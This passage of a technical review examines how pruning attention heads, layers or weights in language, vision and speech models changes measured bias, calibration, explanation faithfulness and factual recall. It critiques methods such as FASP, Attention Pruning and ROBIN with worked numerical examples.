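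Moderate damage is harder to recognise. Random pruning gave GPT-2 a gap of 0.292, well below the gap from pruning by either importance score, at a perplexity of 56.3 instead of 43.6. The randomly pruned model still writes sentences, but we can't tell from these two numbers whether it treats people more evenly or has just become worse at following a prompt about them.

Other bias measures have similar weaknesses. A model that chose at random between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers in StereoSet would get the ideal score of 50, which is one reason the test scores language ability separately. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) used this language score to test several other methods of reducing bias, and found that most of the treated models had become worse at language modelling.

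Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, measured the absolute difference between the probabilities a model gives to "he" and "she" in the same sentence. When Jahan removed the 20 GPT-2 heads most sensitive to gendered pronouns, the average difference fell from 15.3 to 10.5 percentage points. But perplexity rose from 71 to 96, and the StereoSet score rose from 60.2 to 62.3, further from the ideal. A model that gives "he" a probability of 0.40 and "she" 0.10 has a difference of 30 points. If damage cuts both probabilities to a tenth of their original values, the difference falls to 3 points, although "he" is still four times as likely as "she".

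One safeguard is to check the quality of the text used to compute the bias score. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles is only an indirect check, because a model might predict encyclopedia text well and still fail on conversational prompts about identity. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) asked models to choose between social groups, for example whether men or women are more trustworthy, and counted an answer as unfair if it picked one. Masking ten supposedly biased heads in Llama-3.1-8B appeared to cut the share of unfair answers by 12.7 percentage points. But 31% of the masked model's answers could not be classified, so Alam treated the drop as damage to the model and excluded it.

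### Important heads that carry bias

Conventional pruning keeps the heads that matter most for performance. If those heads also carried most of the bias, pruning would tend to preserve it. Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, argue that this is true of CLIP, a family of models that score how well an image matches a caption.

They looked at heads in the last four layers of each model. An existing algorithm matched each head with the five text descriptions that best fitted its output. ChatGPT then named the concept the descriptions shared, such as "locations" or "animals". Three other language models judged whether each description fitted the concept. A head's concept consistency score is the number of descriptions, from 0 to 5, that all three judged to fit. The score measures how interpretable a head is, not its estimated effect on the loss, but heads with a score of 5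 turned out to be important for performance.

Madasu and colleagues switched off all the heads with a score of 5, between 17% and 33% of those they examined. To measure bias, they ranked photographs of faces by how well they matched neutral captions for 104 occupations, such as "A photo of a biologist". They then computed skew, which increases as one group becomes more over-represented among the top 900 photographs. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard image-classification test, and skew by race and gender. Each cell gives the number for the intact model first, then the pruned one.

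| Model and training data | Accuracy (%) | Race skew | Gender skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 65.1 → 56.1 | 61.8 → 60.5 | 41.2 → 41.1 |
| ViT-B-32, DataComp | 55.0 → 53.1 | 49.2 → 48.3 | 21.4 → 21.0 |
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 68.2 → 51.7 | 64.6 → 55.6 | 40.2 → 38.2 |
| ViT-B-16, LAION | 76.9 → 65.6 | 59.2 → 56.7 | 43.6 → 43.1 |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 78.3 → 75.7 | 59.3 → 59.8 | 34.7 → 32.2 |
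| ViT-L-14, LAION | 83.4 → 80.1 | 61.9 → 55.6 | 43.0 → 39.2 |

The evidence on performance is fairly good. Removing the same number of other heads at random reduced accuracy much less, averaged over five draws, than removing the selected heads. The evidence on bias is weaker. Skew fell in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but by less than one point in four of them. On a second set of images, gender skew fell from 4.05 to 1.22 in one model but rose from 0.81 to 2.03 in another, although the paper describes the reductions as consistent.

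Madasu and colleagues also did not measure skew after removing random or low-scoring heads, so the bias results have no control. A model that could no longer recognise signs of an occupation would rank faces more or less arbitrarily, and its skew would fall for the same reason that broken text has a small toxicity gap. General damage probably isn't the whole explanation, because the LAION version of ViT-L-14 lost only about three points of accuracy while its race skew fell by six. But without the control, the study can't show that these heads contribute more to bias than others do. It also didn't test performance-based pruning, which keeps the important heads and removes the rest.

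### Evidence from newer models

The language models in both toxicity-gap studies are old. GPT-2 dates from 2019, GPT-Neo and GPT-J from 2021, and Llama 2 from 2023. None of the versions tested uses grouped-query attention. Developers now train chat models to avoid abusive text, which may leave little toxicity to measure. Jahan's study, from July 2026, still used only BERT, GPT-2 and smaller versions of the two.

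Research on newer models has mostly not examined how performance-based head pruning affects measured bias. Sok and colleagues, who pruned heads in Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 to preserve accuracy, write that the impact on social bias and toxicity "remains to be fully characterized". Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, measured racial bias after removing heads from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but they chose them for their attention to names associated with a race. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) covers the removal of single weights rather than whole heads.

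The closest evidence comes from random sets of heads that Alam masked as a control. Each set had ten heads, about 1% of the model's heads, and Alam discarded the sets that produced too much unusable text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of unfair answers was 76% before masking and between 64% and 100% afterwards. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 71% before and between 60% and 89% afterwards. Alam did not choose these sets for performance, and the test had only 80 questions. Even so, masking a few heads without regard to bias could substantially raise or lower the share of unfair answers, so the bias measured in one pruned model is weak evidence of the bias in another.

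## What pruning changes besides accuracy

A pruned model can be as accurate as the original but differ in its confidence, the words its answers depend on, the facts it gets right and the groups its errors affect. Researchers have mostly studied these changes by removing whole layers or individual weights. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* is an exception because it covers removing heads by an importance score.

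### Confidence after removing attention layers

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five language models with 32 or 36 layers each. Removing an attention layer has the same effect as setting all its mask variables to 0. They ranked the layers by how much each one changed the direction of its input vectors on a small sample of C4, and removed the layers with the smallest change first.

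Removing eight attention layers from Llama-3 8B barely changed its accuracy on two benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 80.6%, compared with 81.5% for the intact model. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it scored 82.3%, compared with 82.1%. With 16 layers removed, accuracy fell to 56.4% on ARC-Easy but only to 80.7% on BoolQ.

They also measured confidence calibration, which has nothing to do with calibration data. A model has good confidence calibration if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_l$ by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and confidence in each bin:

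$$\text{ECE} = \sum_l \frac{|B_l|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_l) - \text{conf}(B_l)\,\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. For 60 of them, its average confidence is 0.9 and 80% are correct. For the other 40, its average confidence is 0.6 and 60% are correct. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Tropeano and colleagues found that calibration got worse in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. It got worse on all eight datasets for Llama-2 but on only four for Qwen-3 8B. In 30 of the 40 combinations, calibration error also fluctuated in ways that accuracy did not.

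Damage to a model can lower its calibration error, just as it can lower the toxicity gap, so a lower error is not always an improvement. Qwen's error fell on the sentiment tests, possibly because both its accuracy and its confidence had dropped. In the extreme case, a model that guesses between two answers with 50% confidence has a calibration error of about zero.

### Explanations after removing attention layers

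The same experiments tested whether explanations of the models' answers still identified the words that mattered. Two standard methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, change the input in many small ways and use the results to rank its words by their influence on the answer. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the model's confidence when the top-ranked words are deleted. A large fall suggests the explanation found the right words. Sufficiency is the fall in confidence when only those words remain, so lower is better.

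By these measures, explanations became less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method. Removing eight attention layers from Llama-2 lowered its comprehensiveness on BoolQ from 0.28 to 0.11, but its accuracy only from 77.7% to 76.5%. People reading the explanations might not notice the change. In a small sample of texts, the explanations matched the words that four annotators marked as relevant almost as well after pruning as before.

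However, comprehensiveness also falls when a model becomes less confident. Suppose removing the key words lowers the probability an intact model gives its answer from 0.95 to 0.55, a difference of 0.40. If a pruned model starts at 0.70 and also drops to 0.55, the difference is only 0.15, even though the key words are the same. Tropeano and colleagues concede that lower confidence may explain part of their result. Lower confidence would also reduce sufficiency, which did often fall, and that fall should count as an improvement. The count of 67 therefore overstates the evidence that pruning makes explanations less faithful.

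Some of the changes were also erratic. Removing one layer from Llama-3 cut its comprehensiveness on BoolQ from 0.38 to 0.09, but removing three more brought it back to 0.34, while accuracy barely changed throughout. The layer removed first was missing in both cases, so its absence alone can't explain the drop.

Accuracy on the sentiment tests was also erratic. Removing a single layer raised Llama-2's score on one set of film reviews from 62.3% to 78.0%. The answers on these tests are very short and each test used only one prompt, so a small shift in the model's probabilities could change many answers.

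### Uncertainty after removing heads

*Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* reports experiments that removed the heads with the lowest first-order Taylor scores and then fine-tuned the model. The experiments covered image classification (ImageNet and CIFAR-100) and sentiment classification with BERT (SST-2). They also tested whether the model's confidence could separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, such as photographs of things outside its categories.

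The table gives each value before and after pruning. The separation score is the chance, in percent, that a familiar input gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. The last column is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass a confidence threshold that lets through 95% of familiar ones.

| Test and heads kept per layer | Accuracy (%) | Loss | Separation score | Unfamiliar inputs let through (%) |
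|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 8 of 12 | 80.7 → 80.7 | 0.71 → 0.79 | 84.4 → 84.4 | 50.3 → 54.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 of 12 | 92.2 → 91.6 | 0.25 → 0.31 | 85.5 → 88.8 | 40.3 → 40.4 |
| SST-2, 6 of 12 | 92.6 → 92.4 | 0.27 → 0.35 | 70.2 → 71.0 | 70.6 → 68.6 |

The loss rose in all three cases while accuracy hardly changed, so the pruned models must have given some correct answers a much lower probability than before. An engineer who tracked only accuracy would have missed this. The results for unfamiliar inputs were mixed, with one clear deterioration on ImageNet and some improvements on the other two tests.

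Some of the damage may come from the fine-tuning. On ImageNet, the calibration error stayed at 0.01 after pruning and rose to 0.02 after fine-tuning. But pruning alone left accuracy at only 66.5% and lowered the separation score for unfamiliar images that resemble ImageNet's from 78.0 to 68.1.

When the team chose heads to preserve accuracy on ImageNet, the pruned model reached 73.4% accuracy and a separation score of 80.8. Choosing heads to preserve the recognition of unfamiliar images instead lowered accuracy to 71.1% and raised the separation score to 81.9. These small differences suggest that the best heads for accuracy are not exactly the best heads for uncertainty.

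The paper also argues mathematically that pruning should hurt more on noisy data than on clean data. Let $\delta$ be the change that pruning makes to the weights $\theta$, $\mathcal{L}_n$ the loss on noisy data, and $H_n$ and $H_t$ the matrices of second derivatives on noisy and clean data. If the model is at a minimum of the clean loss, pruning changes the difference between the noisy and clean losses by about

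$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_n(\theta)^{\top}\delta \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}(H_n - H_t)\,\delta$$

The difference grows if pruning moves the weights in a direction that raises the noisy loss and if the noisy loss curves upward more steeply. The first condition already contains much of the conclusion. The team checked it and found the first term positive on both image tests (0.37 and 1.19). For the second, they compared only the diagonal entries of the two matrices, which isn't enough to establish it. Tran and colleagues used the same kind of expansion for their bound on harm to groups, with a group's data in place of the noisy data.

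### Which facts a compressed model loses

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 compression methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Four were forms of quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The others removed single weights or larger parts such as whole layers, but none removed individual heads.

Mild compression made between 22% and 35% of previously correct answers wrong on PopQA, a set of factual questions about well-known and obscure subjects. The settings were as light as removing 30% of the weights with Wanda or 5% of the layers with ShortGPT, which deletes the layers that change the model's vectors least. Average accuracy stayed fairly stable, so the compressed models must also have correctly answered some questions that the originals got wrong. Many changes in both directions may have been guesses that came out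 differently.

On PopQA, the pruned models kept a larger share of their original accuracy on rare facts than on common ones, though they were still more accurate on common facts in absolute terms. When Wu and colleagues zeroed half the weights in every small block, the share kept was 23 to 40 percentage points above the overall share for rare facts and 4 to 14 points below it for common facts.

These ratios can make a model look resilient on facts where its accuracy was already low. If accuracy falls from 50% to 30% on common facts and from 10% to 8% on rare ones, the model keeps 60% of its accuracy on the common facts and 80% on the rare ones. Some of its correct answers on the rare facts may also have been easy guesses that a pruned model can still make. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

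After mild to moderate compression, the models' median confidence in their newly wrong answers was about 0.4 to 0.6. Wu and colleagues describe this as remaining confident, which sounds more alarming than it is. They had first adjusted the confidence values to match how often the answers were correct, and a well-calibrated model is wrong half the time when its confidence is 0.5. Even so, a user could not rely on low confidence to reveal which facts the model had lost.

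Accuracy collapsed under three severe compression methods, all forms of 2-bit quantization. Confidence fell almost to zero with two of them but stayed around 0.4 with the third. Calibration error fell most in models that had lost nearly all their accuracy, because their confidence was also close to zero.

### Bias after removing weights or layers

Earlier research on compression and bias produced conflicting results. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) found in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* that compressed image networks could keep nearly the same overall accuracy while making many more errors on a small set of under-represented examples. According to Wu and colleagues, Gonçalves and Strubell (2023) found that quantization reduced stereotype scores in language models, while Ramesh, Chavan and colleagues (2023) found that it made models less fair on practical tasks. *Pruning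 for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* also cites a finding that removing rows of weights reduced bias in speech models.

An overall bias score can stay the same because changes for different groups cancel out. Wu and colleagues measured how often a model preferred the stereotyped answer. If group $g$ has $N_g$ of the $N$ questions and its rate changes by $\Delta B_g$, the overall change is

$$\Delta B = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\,\Delta B_g$$

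The WinoBias benchmark tests how a model decides which of two workers a pronoun refers to. After ShortGPT removed 15% of Llama's layers, the preference for stereotyped answers rose by about 7 percentage points on the male examples and fell by about 9 on the female ones. If the two groups are the same size, the overall preference fell by only about 1 point.

The largest shifts were in very small groups. In Llama pruned with SparseGPT, the rate for "secretary" fell by 53 points, while the overall rate fell by 2. In Qwen with 10% of its layers removed, the rate for questions about Down's syndrome rose by 37.5 points. These are the most extreme of many group results, so chance probably exaggerates them. The 95% confidence interval for secretaries was a fall of 14 to 78 points, and the interval for Down's syndrome included zero.

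*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* reports a larger experiment on pruning individual weights in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. The researchers removed 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers, choosing them at random, by magnitude or with Wanda. They then asked each model 12,148 questions from BBQ, a bias test, five times each. No question gave enough information to identify the person it asked about, so the correct answer was always "unknown". A model choosing at random among the three options would give the stereotyped answer a third of the time.

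The table shows results for the intact model and for models with 50% and 70% of their weights removed by Wanda.

| Model | Perplexity | Stereotyped answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.9 → 13.1 → 67.7 | 6.5 → 6.5 → 33.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.4 → 4.5 → 7.1 | 28.2 → 51.9 → 40.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.4 → 5.7 → 19.4 | 14.9 → 14.4 → 38.1 |

Mistral at 50% pruning is the most worrying case. Its perplexity rose by only 3.5%, but it gave stereotyped answers more than half the time, far more often than random choice would. The rate rose in all five bias categories, and for race and ethnicity it went from 18% to 43%. But in the other two models, stereotyped answers were no more common overall at 50% than before pruning, so the title's general claim holds for only one of the three models at that level.

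At 70%, the rate rose in all three models, but mainly because they answered "unknown" less often. Gemma's share of "unknown" answers fell from 92.9% to 33.7%, which left its answers almost evenly divided among the three options.

After pruning, the models gave many more stereotyped answers, which is harmful. But among the answers that named a group, the stereotyped share fell from 92% to 50% in Gemma, from 71% to 55% in Mistral and from 74% to 52% in Phi, so those answers were split much more evenly between stereotyped and non-stereotyped choices.

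The paper also reports that 48% to 59% of questions with no stereotyped answers before pruning had at least one after 70% pruning. Random guessing would produce at least one stereotyped answer in five tries on 87% of questions if the model guessed afresh each time, and on 33% if it repeated its first guess. The reported figures lie between the two, so guessing alone could account for them.

### Group gaps in a pruned speech model

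*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* tests how removing layers from the top of Whisper's encoder affects accuracy for different groups of speakers. The researchers removed layers two at a time, without using an importance score, and after each cut they retrained the small network that connects the encoder to a language model. The table shows word error rates in percent for the largest encoder, which has 32 layers, on 26,417 recordings.

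| Layers removed | All speakers | Asian speakers | Black speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6 | 13.7 | 27.2 | 13.5 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1 | 13.1 | 28.1 | 15.0 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 25.2 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 18.0 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 22.2 | 42.8 | 20.6 | 1.93 |
| 8 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 51.0 | 24.5 | 1.92 |

The difference between the two groups nearly doubled, but the ratio ended slightly lower than it began. Black speakers had by far the largest increase in errors per hundred words, while Asian speakers' error rate grew slightly faster in relative terms. Native Hawaiian speakers started with the lowest error rate, 13.4%, and had the largest relative increase, to 31.4%. So the group that started worst off was not the worst affected on every measure.

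The gender gap grew from 3.3 to 11.1 percentage points, with men worse off. The age gap narrowed, but only because errors grew more slowly for the oldest speakers, who started with the highest error rate. On a second collection of English recordings, the ratio of error rates between speakers with Indian or South Asian accents and those with US accents barely fell, from 1.42 to 1.39.

Further training did not close the racial gap. With eight encoder layers removed, adding LoRA, a set of small trainable matrices, to the language model lowered the overall error rate from 37.6% to 33.0%, but the error-rate ratio between Black and Asian speakers rose to 2.22. Each version of the system was trained only once, so small differences between versions could be due to chance.

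### Calibration data for opinion summaries

*Less Is More?* tests whether the choice of calibration data affects a third kind of fairness: whether a summary represents opposing opinions in the same proportions as the original texts. The research team removed up to 40% of the individual weights in TinyLlama, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, then had the models summarise political tweets and product reviews. Each calibration set contained 128 groups of texts. Some sets held opinions from only one side, while others were balanced or mixtures. The team built further sets from inputs that the unpruned model had summarised fairly or with bias.

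Fairness generally declined as pruning removed more weights. The pruning method mattered more than the calibration set when results were averaged over all the calibration sets for each method and over all the methods for each calibration set. These averages can hide combinations in which the choice of calibration set made a large difference.

When Wanda was used to remove 30% of Llama-3-8B's weights, calibrating on right-leaning tweets improved the political balance of the model's summaries by 0.08, while calibrating on left-leaning tweets worsened it by 0.18. At 20% pruning, both sets worsened it by 0.14. It is hard to tell whether the contrast at 30% is a real effect of the calibration data or variation between pruned models.

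### What carries over to attention heads

Group changes can cancel out arithmetically whatever an engineer removes, because the formula for $\Delta B$ is the same for a model with pruned heads as for one with missing layers.

The sizes and directions of the changes do not carry over from Wanda to head pruning. Wanda damages many heads a little, whereas head pruning deletes some and leaves the rest intact. Even with the same method and pruning level, stereotyped answers nearly doubled in Mistral but did not change in Gemma.

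*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* suggests that Wanda keeps the weights most active in ordinary text and removes others that help a model recognise when it lacks information. Similarly, a head that helps a model answer "unknown" might have little effect on the loss on web text and so be among the first removed. But the paper leaves open whether its result extends to heads, since removing a whole head is much less selective than removing single weights.

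To find out how pruning heads affects different groups, an engineer would have to test the pruned model on each group separately, with enough questions for each. If a model gives stereotyped answers about half the time, a rate based on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so shifts of 7 or 9 points like those on WinoBias would be hard to tell from chance.

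## Adding bias to the ranking of heads

*Bias A-head?* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) applies Michel and colleagues' gradient score to bias. It replaces the task loss with a word-association test and ranks heads by how much each one adds to the test result.

### The gradient of a word-association test

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) checks whether a model's vectors for stereotyped words lie closer to its vectors for one group than for another. For gender, it needs four lists: female words $A$ ("she", "woman"), male words $B$ ("he", "man"), words stereotypically linked with women $X$ (such as "emotional"), and words stereotypically linked with men $Y$ (such as "doctor"). The association of a word $w$ with the female words is

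$$s(w) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w, a) \;-\; \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w, b)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The test compares the average association of the two stereotyped lists and divides the difference by the standard deviation over all their words:

$$|\text{SEAT}| = \frac{\bigl|\,\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)\,\bigr|}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\; s(w)}$$

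If the averages are 0.08 and 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.05, the result is 1.2. With lists of equal length it can't exceed 2. Yang and colleagues used 222 pairs of gendered words and 84 stereotyped words, and took the vectors from the model's last layer as it processed news commentary. Their bias score for head $h$ is

$$b_h = \frac{\partial\, |\text{SEAT}|}{\partial \xi_h}$$

To first order, removing the head changes $|\text{SEAT}|$ by $-b_h$. A head with a positive score adds to the measured bias, and a head with a negative score counteracts it.

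Training drives the average gradient of the loss to zero but not the gradient of SEAT, so the sign of the SEAT gradient is informative. The formula takes the absolute value of the test result, not of the gradient, so any move away from zero counts as bias, whichever gender the association favours.

In BERT, 45 of the 144 heads had positive scores, most of them close to zero. The table shows the effect of masking different sets of heads. Pseudo-perplexity is a version of perplexity for models like BERT, which fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one.

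| Heads masked in BERT | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| 3 with the highest scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| 3 with the most negative scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| 3 at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 at random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

The changes go in the directions the scores predict, but they are small. Masking three heads raises perplexity by less than 2% and hardly changes accuracy on a set of language-understanding tasks. It lowers SEAT by only 10%, and masking the other 42 positive heads as well doesn't lower it any further. Evidently, adding up these scores predicts the effect of masking several heads together no better than adding up importance scores does.

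Yang and colleagues had used SEAT both to choose the heads and to evaluate the result, so they repeated the test with a second measure. It compares how much a stereotyped word raises the probability of "she" and of "he" in the same sentence. Masking the 20 highest-scoring heads reduced the association of women with arts rather than mathematics from 1.23 to 0.71, and with arts rather than science from 0.97 to 0.70. The association with family rather than career stayed at about 1.39, and it rose to 1.57 when they masked all 45 heads. So the heads chosen with SEAT affect some other measures of gender bias, but not all.

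### FASP: protect some heads, then rank the rest by bias

The toxicity gap has no convenient gradient. A model has to choose actual words before a classifier can rate them, and that choice doesn't vary smoothly with a mask variable. Zayed and colleagues therefore use ablation in their method, fairness-aware structured pruning (FASP). For each head $h$ they compute two differences:

$$z_{\text{ppl}}(h) = \text{ppl}(\xi_h = 1) - \text{ppl}(\xi_h = 0), \qquad z_{\text{bias}}(h) = \text{gap}(\xi_h = 1) - \text{gap}(\xi_h = 0)$$

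Both subtract the value without the head from the value with it. If removing a head raises perplexity, its $z_{\text{ppl}}$ is negative and the model needs it. If removing a head lowers the toxicity gap, its $z_{\text{bias}}$ is positive and the head contributes to bias. The algorithm has two settings, the share $\gamma$ of heads to protect and the share $\alpha$ to remove:

1. Compute $z_{\text{ppl}}$ for every head.
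2. Protect the fraction $\gamma$ of heads with the lowest values.
3. Compute $z_{\text{bias}}$ for the heads that remain.
4. Remove the heads with the highest values until a fraction $\alpha$ of all the model's heads is gone.

Suppose a model has five heads, a perplexity of 20.0 and a toxicity gap of 0.40.

| Head | Perplexity without it | $z_{\text{ppl}}$ | Gap without it | $z_{\text{bias}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
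| A | 26.0 | −6.0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B | 22.0 | −2.0 | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| C | 20.3 | −0.3 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| D | 20.1 | −0.1 | 0.43 | −0.03 |
| E | 19.9 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

With $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, FASP protects A and B and removes C. Ranking by perplexity alone would instead remove E, which has almost no effect on the gap, while ranking by bias alone would remove A and raise perplexity to 26. With $\alpha = 0.6$, FASP would have to remove C, D and E, even though the gap is larger without D.

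Dasu and colleagues describe the algorithm differently. They say it sorts heads from the highest $z_{\text{ppl}}$ to the lowest and protects those at the top, which would be the heads the model needs least. If their code does the same, their tests of FASP understate how well it works.

### What FASP achieved

Zayed and colleagues chose $\gamma$ on a fifth of the prompts and tested on the rest. Protecting 30% of the heads gave the best balance in five of the six models, while the best figure for GPT-Neo 1.3B was 60%. They report reductions in gender bias of 19% for DistilGPT-2, 19.5% for GPT-2, 39.5% and 34.7% for the two GPT-Neo models, 23% for GPT-J and 8% for Llama 2.

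Ranking heads by bias alone usually reduced the gap more, but often left perplexity unacceptably high. Protecting a share of the heads from pruning therefore helps keep perplexity down. As that share shrank, perplexity rose in every model and the gap generally fell.

The paper describes the loss of performance as slight. In later tests by Dasu and colleagues, FASP raised perplexity by 33% on GPT-2 and on the smaller GPT-Neo, but not at all on Llama 2. They chose the pruning rate with the smallest gap, which tends to remove more heads.

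Damaged models can look fair, so FASP should be compared with other pruned models of similar perplexity. On GPT-J, FASP gave a gap of 0.288 at a perplexity of 13.2, well below the 0.370 that pruning by gradient score gave at 13.3. On GPT-2, FASP gave 0.270 at 58.1, while the best random pruning gave 0.292 at 56.3. The 0.022 difference in gap is about the size of the variation between runs, so most of FASP's apparent benefit on GPT-2 could come from general damage to the model.

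### Whether the benefit extends to other biases

On the three smallest models, Zayed and colleagues also computed $z_{\text{bias}}$ for race, nationality, sexual orientation and religion. A head's scores for gender, race, nationality and sexual orientation were positively correlated, and removing heads because of their effect on gender bias also reduced the other three biases.

The head scores for religious bias were the exception. They had little or no positive correlation with the scores for most other biases, and in DistilGPT-2 they correlated negatively with those for gender bias. Pruning that model for gender bias slightly increased religious bias, while in GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-Neo religious bias fell.

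The paper also lists the 20% of GPT-2's heads with the most impact on each of the five biases. One head is on all five lists and another is on four. If the lists were unrelated, we would expect about one of the 144 heads to be on exactly four lists and only 0.05 to be on all five, so only the head on all five is unusual. The correlations and the effects of removing the heads are better evidence of a shared cause than the overlap between lists. Alam raises the separate question of whether these scores identify biased heads at all.

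### Attention Pruning: searching over sets of heads

FASP measures each head with all the others in place, and Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of several removals need not add up. Dasu and colleagues try to avoid this problem by scoring whole sets of heads. In their method, Attention Pruning, the cost of removing a set $s$ is

$$\text{cost}(s) = \epsilon \cdot \text{gap}(s) + (1 - \epsilon) \cdot \text{ppl}(s)$$

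where both quantities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Outside its protected share, FASP ignores differences in perplexity. Here they always count, and $\epsilon$ sets how much. The team used 0.5 for four of the models, 0.8 for GPT-2 and 0.88 for DistilGPT-2.

Measuring one set of heads in Llama 2 takes about 13 minutes, far too long to search through many sets. The team therefore measured between 27,000 and 57,000 randomly pruned versions of each model and trained two small neural networks on the results. From a string of zeros and ones that marks the removed heads, one network predicts the toxicity gap and the other predicts perplexity.

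One pruned version of GPT-Neo 125M had a perplexity above a trillion, and dividing all the perplexities by that number would have made values such as 37 and 45 indistinguishable. The team capped the high values first so that the network could distinguish between good versions and still identify broken ones.

They then searched with simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse solution in order to escape a dead end:

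1. Start with a random set of heads to remove.
2. Add one random head to the set or take one out, within limits on the size of the set.
3. Predict the new cost with the two networks.
4. If the cost has not risen, keep the change. If it has risen by $\Delta$, keep the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.
5. Lower the temperature $T$ a little and repeat from step 2.

The search accepts a rise of 0.02 with probability 0.67 when $T$ is 0.05, but with probability 0.14 when $T$ has dropped to 0.01, so it explores widely at first and becomes more selective later. The networks can evaluate about 2,940 sets a second, or 32 million in the three hours allowed. At the end, the team removed the best set from the real model and measured the gap and perplexity directly.

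The networks' errors in predicting bias are large for this purpose, although the paper calls the networks accurate. The mean squared error on held-out data was between 0.0038 and 0.0073, so the typical error was 0.06 to 0.09. That is more than the difference between Attention Pruning and FASP on any of the six models. Part of the error is noise, because the team measured the gap on only 10% to 20% of the validation prompts each time.

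The final measurements don't depend on the predictions being right, but the search may have missed better sets of heads. On Llama 2, a search for low bias alone ended with a gap of 0.370, worse than the 0.317 from a search that also had to keep perplexity low.

### Attention Pruning compared with FASP

The table shows how much each method changed perplexity and the toxicity gap for gender, relative to the unpruned model. Dasu and colleagues ran both methods.

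| Model | FASP: gap | FASP: perplexity | Attention Pruning: gap | Attention Pruning: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | −28% | +20% | −33% | +15% |
| GPT-2 | −33% | +33% | −37% | +19% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | −45% | +33% | −40% | +18% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | −22% | +11% | −34% | +6% |
| GPT-J 6B | −35% | +13% | −41% | +13% |
| Llama 2 7B | −15% | 0% | −21% | +6% |

Attention Pruning did better on both measures in four models. On GPT-J its gap was 0.264, against 0.288 for FASP, and both had a perplexity of about 13.2. On GPT-Neo 125M it had the lower perplexity, but FASP had the smaller gap (0.221 against 0.241). On Llama 2 it had the smaller gap (0.316 against 0.342), but it raised perplexity from 6.78 to 7.22, while FASP left perplexity unchanged.

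The lead is less secure than it looks from the count of four out of six. On GPT-2 the gaps were 0.255 and 0.270, each with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Those deviations come from generating text several times with the same pruned model, so they don't include the variation between annealing searches.

The choice of FASP's pruning rate also affects the comparison. Selecting the rate with the lowest gap, whatever the perplexity, favours FASP on the gap but penalises it on perplexity. A lower rate might have given GPT-2 a much better perplexity with a slightly larger gap. It would be fairer to compare the two methods at equal perplexity across a range of rates.

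Here too, choosing the heads for gender narrowed the gaps for race, nationality, sexual orientation and age in all six models. In GPT-Neo 125M the gap for sexual orientation dropped from 0.792 to 0.494, and in Llama 2 the gap for race dropped from 0.458 to 0.385. The team didn't test religion, the one bias that had increased under FASP.

### Removing part of a head's output

A head that contributes to bias may also do something useful, and removing the whole head removes both. Jahan tries to separate the two with a method called ROBIN, which selects 20 heads and removes only a few directions from their outputs.

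ROBIN runs the model on pairs of sentences that differ only in their gendered pronouns, taken from WinoBias. For each selected head, it subtracts the output on one sentence from the output on the other. From up to 400 of these differences, it finds the four directions that account for most of the variation. If the rows of a matrix $V_h$ are those directions and $x_h$ is the head's output, the modified output is

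$$x_h' = x_h - V_h^{\top} V_h\, x_h$$

For example, if a head's output is (3, 2) and the only direction to remove is (1, 0), the modified output is (0, 2). In GPT-2 each head's output has 64 entries, so ROBIN removes four of 64 directions.

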